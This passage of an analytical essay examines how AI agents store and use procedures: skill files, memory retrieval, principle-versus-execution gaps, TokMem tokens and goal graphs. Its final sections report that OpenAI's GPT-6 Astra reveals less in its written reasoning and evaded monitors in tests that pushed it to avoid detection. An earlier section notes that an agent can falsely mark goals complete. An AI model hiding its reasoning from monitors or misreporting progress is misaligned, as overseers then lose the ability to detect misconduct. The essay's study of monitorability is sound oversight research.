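The file is easy to read, and a Python programmer can check the code. The code extracts only the first page, because Python counts from 0. Taken literally, the file would have Claude return one page of a ten-page document, but a sample test for this skill in Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* requires all ten. The skill's author relies on Claude to treat the code as an example and work out the rest. Anthropic encourages this by advising authors to leave out whatever Claude already knows. This makes the files shorter but leaves more of the procedure in the weights, where nobody can read it.

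Authors can also decide how much freedom to leave the agent. For reviewing code, Anthropic suggests a short list of things to look for. For moving a database to a new format, where the order of steps is critical, it suggests giving Claude one exact command and telling it not to change the command. The command runs an ordinary program, which a person can check like any other. A single folder can combine facts, loose advice and fixed procedures, as Winograd wanted frames to do.

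Anthropic describes a skill for sales data with a rule to exclude test accounts. Claude reads the skill but doesn't apply the rule when it writes a query for a regional report. Anthropic made up the example to show skill authors what to watch for, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. It suggests making the rule more prominent. Anthropic also warns that instructions that work perfectly for its Opus models may need more detail for the smaller Haiku. A manager can therefore confirm that a rule is correct and still not know whether Claude will apply it, much as QA3's users could write true axioms that the program failed to use.

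The descriptions are control knowledge, since Claude uses them to decide when to use each skill. They work like the patterns in PLANNER's theorems, but the matching is looser. If a company adds a skill for invoices and a user uploads an invoice as a PDF, both the invoice skill and the PDF skill might seem to fit. The author of the PDF skill can't tell from that skill's file alone which one Claude will choose. Such overlaps are likely in large collections, and Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) mentions hundreds of skills in active use within the company. Other developers use the format too, and *Agent Skill best practices* gives similar advice to users of Google's Gemini CLI agent.

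### Remembering how to wash a salt shaker

Some agents also keep records of past tasks and look them up later. An agent that has learned to wash an apple and put it in a cabinet could use the same steps to wash a salt shaker and put it in a drawer, but the descriptions of the two tasks share few words. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) tested whether search methods could find the right record in such cases, using tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text.

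The usual search method turns each record into a list of numbers and picks the records whose lists are most similar to the request's. It worked well for familiar objects and much worse for new ones. The results were far more stable when a language model first rewrote each record as a summary without object names, such as "heat item → locate cold storage → place item". The version that was easier for a person to read was therefore also more useful to the agent, although the comparison covered only 18 familiar and 18 unfamiliar requests, and a language model judged which records were relevant.

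### Right principle, wrong answer

In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) scored whether a model had the right idea separately from whether it carried that idea out correctly. The problems involved two cafés competing for tourists at a seaside resort, where each tourist chooses the café with the lower total of price and walking inconvenience. In three of the eight problems, the model had to infer something hidden, such as the rival café's costs from its prices. It might correctly explain that a low price points to low costs and then calculate the wrong figure.

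Singh tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, the second of which reasons at length before answering. Each model answered every problem three times for each combination of three wordings and five conditions, giving 720 answers. In the "separation" condition, the model had to state the relevant principles, then make predictions, then decide. A larger model, GPT-5.2, graded the answers. The table shows some results for the three inference problems, with 27 answers per row.

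| Model and condition | Right principle | Right execution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no extra instructions | 29.6% | 0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, separation | 33.3% | 3.7% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no extra instructions | 37.0% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, separation | 25.9% | 25.9% | 14.8% |

Singh's conclusion that separation completely closed the gap for GPT-5-mini is too generous. It rests on the two rates becoming equal, but they did so partly because the number of answers with the right principle fell from ten to seven, while the number with correct execution rose from five to seven. A gap can also remain when the rates are equal, because the right principle and the right execution may be in different answers. The gap column seems to count answers with the right principle and the wrong execution, since this fits every row. If so, GPT-5-mini got both right in two answers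 without separation and three with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The grading also seems to have been strict. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 7.7 out of 10 on one of the three problems but never got credit for correct execution, so a rate of 0% doesn't mean its work was worthless. Singh checked the grader by scoring 180 answers by hand, and 176 scores matched exactly, but this check covered only the ten-point scores.

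Across all eight problems, making a model state its principles first raised GPT-5-mini's average score by 0.31 points and lowered GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.40. Asking the models to argue against their own conclusions lowered GPT-5-mini's average by 1.47 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.57.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

Larger models may have a similar problem. In *InvestPhilBench*, Chen and Qu (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on the decision procedures of well-known investors. In their account, Warren Buffett's procedure has six steps, and the first is to reject any business he doesn't understand well. He has put pharmaceutical companies in that category, so a model applying his procedure to one should reject it at the first step and stop. A model that goes on to discuss the share price has failed, even if the discussion is good.

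On questions about reconstructing such procedures, Claude's overall score was 0.932 out of 1. When Chen and Qu graded the steps individually, the leading models scored only about 0.77, and between 0.57 and 0.62 when they had to apply a procedure to a new situation. Fluent writing had raised the overall score. Chen and Qu call these results preliminary, partly because they used a mixture of judges. The models also worked from memory, so some may not have known the procedure. Giving them the written procedure, as a skill would, could show whether they didn't know it or couldn't use it, and Chen and Qu plan a full test of this kind.

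*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) asks factual questions about the same situation in which an agent has to act. It finds that every strong system tested, including a reasoning model, erred mainly by choosing the wrong action despite knowing the relevant facts. Some systems failed to combine the facts, some responded to irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong sub-goal. One system, JEV, understood the state of the ALFWorld household almost perfectly, but stating the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, which no amount of extra facts could do. This supports Winograd's old complaint about theorem provers, because JEV lacked control knowledge.

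In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents in simple grid worlds often represented the relevant information more reliably than they acted on it. They warn that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

The gap between what a model can state and how it acts can be large even when the required step is simple. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), language models saw a history in which a source had reported the opposite of every result. When the Qwen models in the study correctly said that the source was lying, they still took its next report at face value more than 80% of the time. But the study used separate prompts to ask whether the source was lying and which option to choose. The models might have chosen better if they had first written down that the source was lying.

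*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compares a model's answers with its internal activity. A probe of Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model, distinguished dangerous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the dangerous ones. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but subtracting the figures is misleading because the AUC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while the detection rate also depends on how readily the model calls a case dangerous. As the Sokoban experiments showed, a probe can also find information that a network doesn't use.

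*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that can write a correct algorithm but make mistakes when they carry it out themselves. For tasks with an exact method, they can instead write the algorithm as a program and have the computer run it. This improves competence and makes the procedure easier to inspect, since a person can check the program, but the model still has to recognise when to use this approach.

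### Replacing the instructions with one token

An agent that uses written procedures has to read them again for each new task. *TokMem* (Wu, Hao and Mou, 2025) replaces the text of each procedure with a single trained token. In the paper's largest model, this token is a list of about 4,000 numbers, placed where the numbers for an ordinary word would go. Training adjusts the list until the token makes the model respond correctly on a set of examples. Given a question, the model chooses a token and then writes its answer.

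Replacing a long procedure with one token can considerably reduce the number of comparisons a language model makes between tokens. That number grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A 1,000-token procedure and a 200-token question give 1,200², or 1.44 million, pairs. With one token in place of the procedure, there are about 40,000.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 language tasks and on a set of 50 software tools, where the model had to choose the right tools and supply their inputs. These are the scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model they used:

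| Method | Language tasks | Choosing tools | Supplying inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 29.5 | – | – |
| Descriptions of all tools, with two examples | – | 76.0 | 53.8 |
| Examples retrieved as text | 42.6 | 82.6 | 59.9 |
| Fine-tuning (training a small set of added weights) | 61.6 | 98.1 | 87.6 |
| TokMem | 64.8 | 99.1 | 89.3 |

TokMem did much better than text and slightly better than fine-tuning, but the comparison between readable and compiled procedures was uneven. For the language tasks, each token was trained on 500 examples, while the text method only looked up examples and had no carefully written instructions. With 1,000 tasks stored, the text method found the right one only 79.7% of the time, compared with 97.5% for TokMem. In the tool test, Wu and colleagues first trained the model itself on other tools to adapt it to such tokens. Without that step, TokMem scored 82.8 and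 62.8, about the same as retrieved text. A large model with a well-written skill might do much better than the text methods in the table.

Nobody can look at 4,000 numbers and tell whether they include a rule about test accounts. A person can correct a mistake in a skill by editing a line, but to correct one in a token, they have to collect new examples, retrain the token and test the result.

The tokens do keep some modularity, since a programmer can add a procedure without retraining the others and can see which token the model chose. McCarthy had associated this kind of independence with readable sentences. It isn't complete, though, because the tokens compete for selection. New tokens tended to contain larger numbers, which gave them higher scores and crowded out older ones. Wu and colleagues therefore rescaled each new token:

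**new token = trained token × (average length of old tokens ÷ length of trained token)**

Length here means the list's length as a vector. If the old tokens have an average length of 2 and the new one has a length of 6, every number in the new token is divided by 3. This rescaling reduced forgetting of earlier procedures, especially in smaller models.

### An explicit graph of goals

Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, argue for making procedures more explicit. They think language models often fail at long tasks because they lose track of what has to happen first, even when they know the facts. Their remedy is a graph that links each goal to its prerequisites. In Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools, part of it would be:

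- Making a diamond axe takes sticks and diamonds.
- Mining diamonds takes an iron pickaxe.
- Making an iron pickaxe takes sticks and iron ingots.
- Making iron ingots takes fuel, a furnace and iron ore.

The agent retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and the language model turns it into a plan. In the strictest version, the system rejects any action that comes before its prerequisites. Leung and colleagues call the graph procedural memory, but each link is a statement that is true or false regardless of how the agent uses it. The graph is therefore declarative knowledge about how to do things, and a Minecraft player can check it one link at a time.

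The evidence comes from an earlier evaluation on 66 Minecraft tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Using Llama 3.2-Vision, the agent with a goal graph succeeded in 72.3% of attempts at tasks involving gold and 66.1% of those involving diamonds. With Gemma 3, the figures were 72.2% and 31.7%. No alternative method exceeded 7.5% on gold or 11.5% on diamonds. The way the knowledge was organised made a large difference. One alternative used a more general graph of facts from the same sources, with about 11 times as many links. On the easier stone tasks, it succeeded in 37.8% of attempts with Llama, compared with 80.0% for the goal graph.

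These results are strong, but Minecraft suits the method well because its recipes are fixed and players have already written them down. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the approach in the other fields they discuss, such as medicine and manufacturing. Their table of trade-offs, in which goal graphs are easier to inspect than fine-tuned models, lists expectations rather than measurements. They also note that the cost of collecting and maintaining expert knowledge was a main reason expert systems failed to scale. A language model can now extract the graph from documents, but it may put steps in the wrong order, which is the mistake the graph is supposed to prevent.

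Even a correct graph can give a person false confidence. If the model has a stone pickaxe but marks the iron one as done, the record will show an orderly series of completed goals without revealing the error. Leung and colleagues consider this the most dangerous kind of failure. For important goals, they recommend using evidence from the environment, such as the player's inventory, instead of the model's judgement.

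### Reading a model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning gives people something to inspect even when nobody has written a procedure for the task. Its value for inspection depends partly on whether the model needs it to reach the answer. If a problem takes more steps than the model can manage internally, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the text is part of the process. On an easier problem, the model can reach the answer without the text, which may then be incomplete or misleading. Haiku, for example, had already found the answer when it gave its mistaken account of addition.

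Good written reasoning doesn't guarantee an equally good answer either. In one of Singh's problems, the model had to use sales figures to determine whether the inconvenience of walking grew in proportion to distance or to its square. GPT-5-mini performed the right test but drew the wrong conclusion. Its reasoning scored 5.9 out of 10 on average and its conclusions only 3.6, so someone who checked only the reasoning would have expected better answers.

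AI companies also check this text for signs of misconduct, usually with the help of another model. The text doesn't have to be complete for this, but it must contain enough for a reader to notice that something is wrong, a property called monitorability. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

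When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged that monitorability had decreased. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests where OpenAI pushed the model to avoid detection, OpenAI's monitors missed the behaviour they were meant to detect.

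OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is reassuring if the flags are equally reliable for both models. But if the flags depend partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

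OpenAI suggests the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning, which fits the idea that models depend on their written reasoning for harder problems. It also concludes that people need ways to audit models beyond reading what they write. The Jacobian lens is one candidate.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly, as the Sokoban network did during its ticks. This raises a further concern, because a model can do more computation between one written word and the next, where there is nothing for a person to read. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged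 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.
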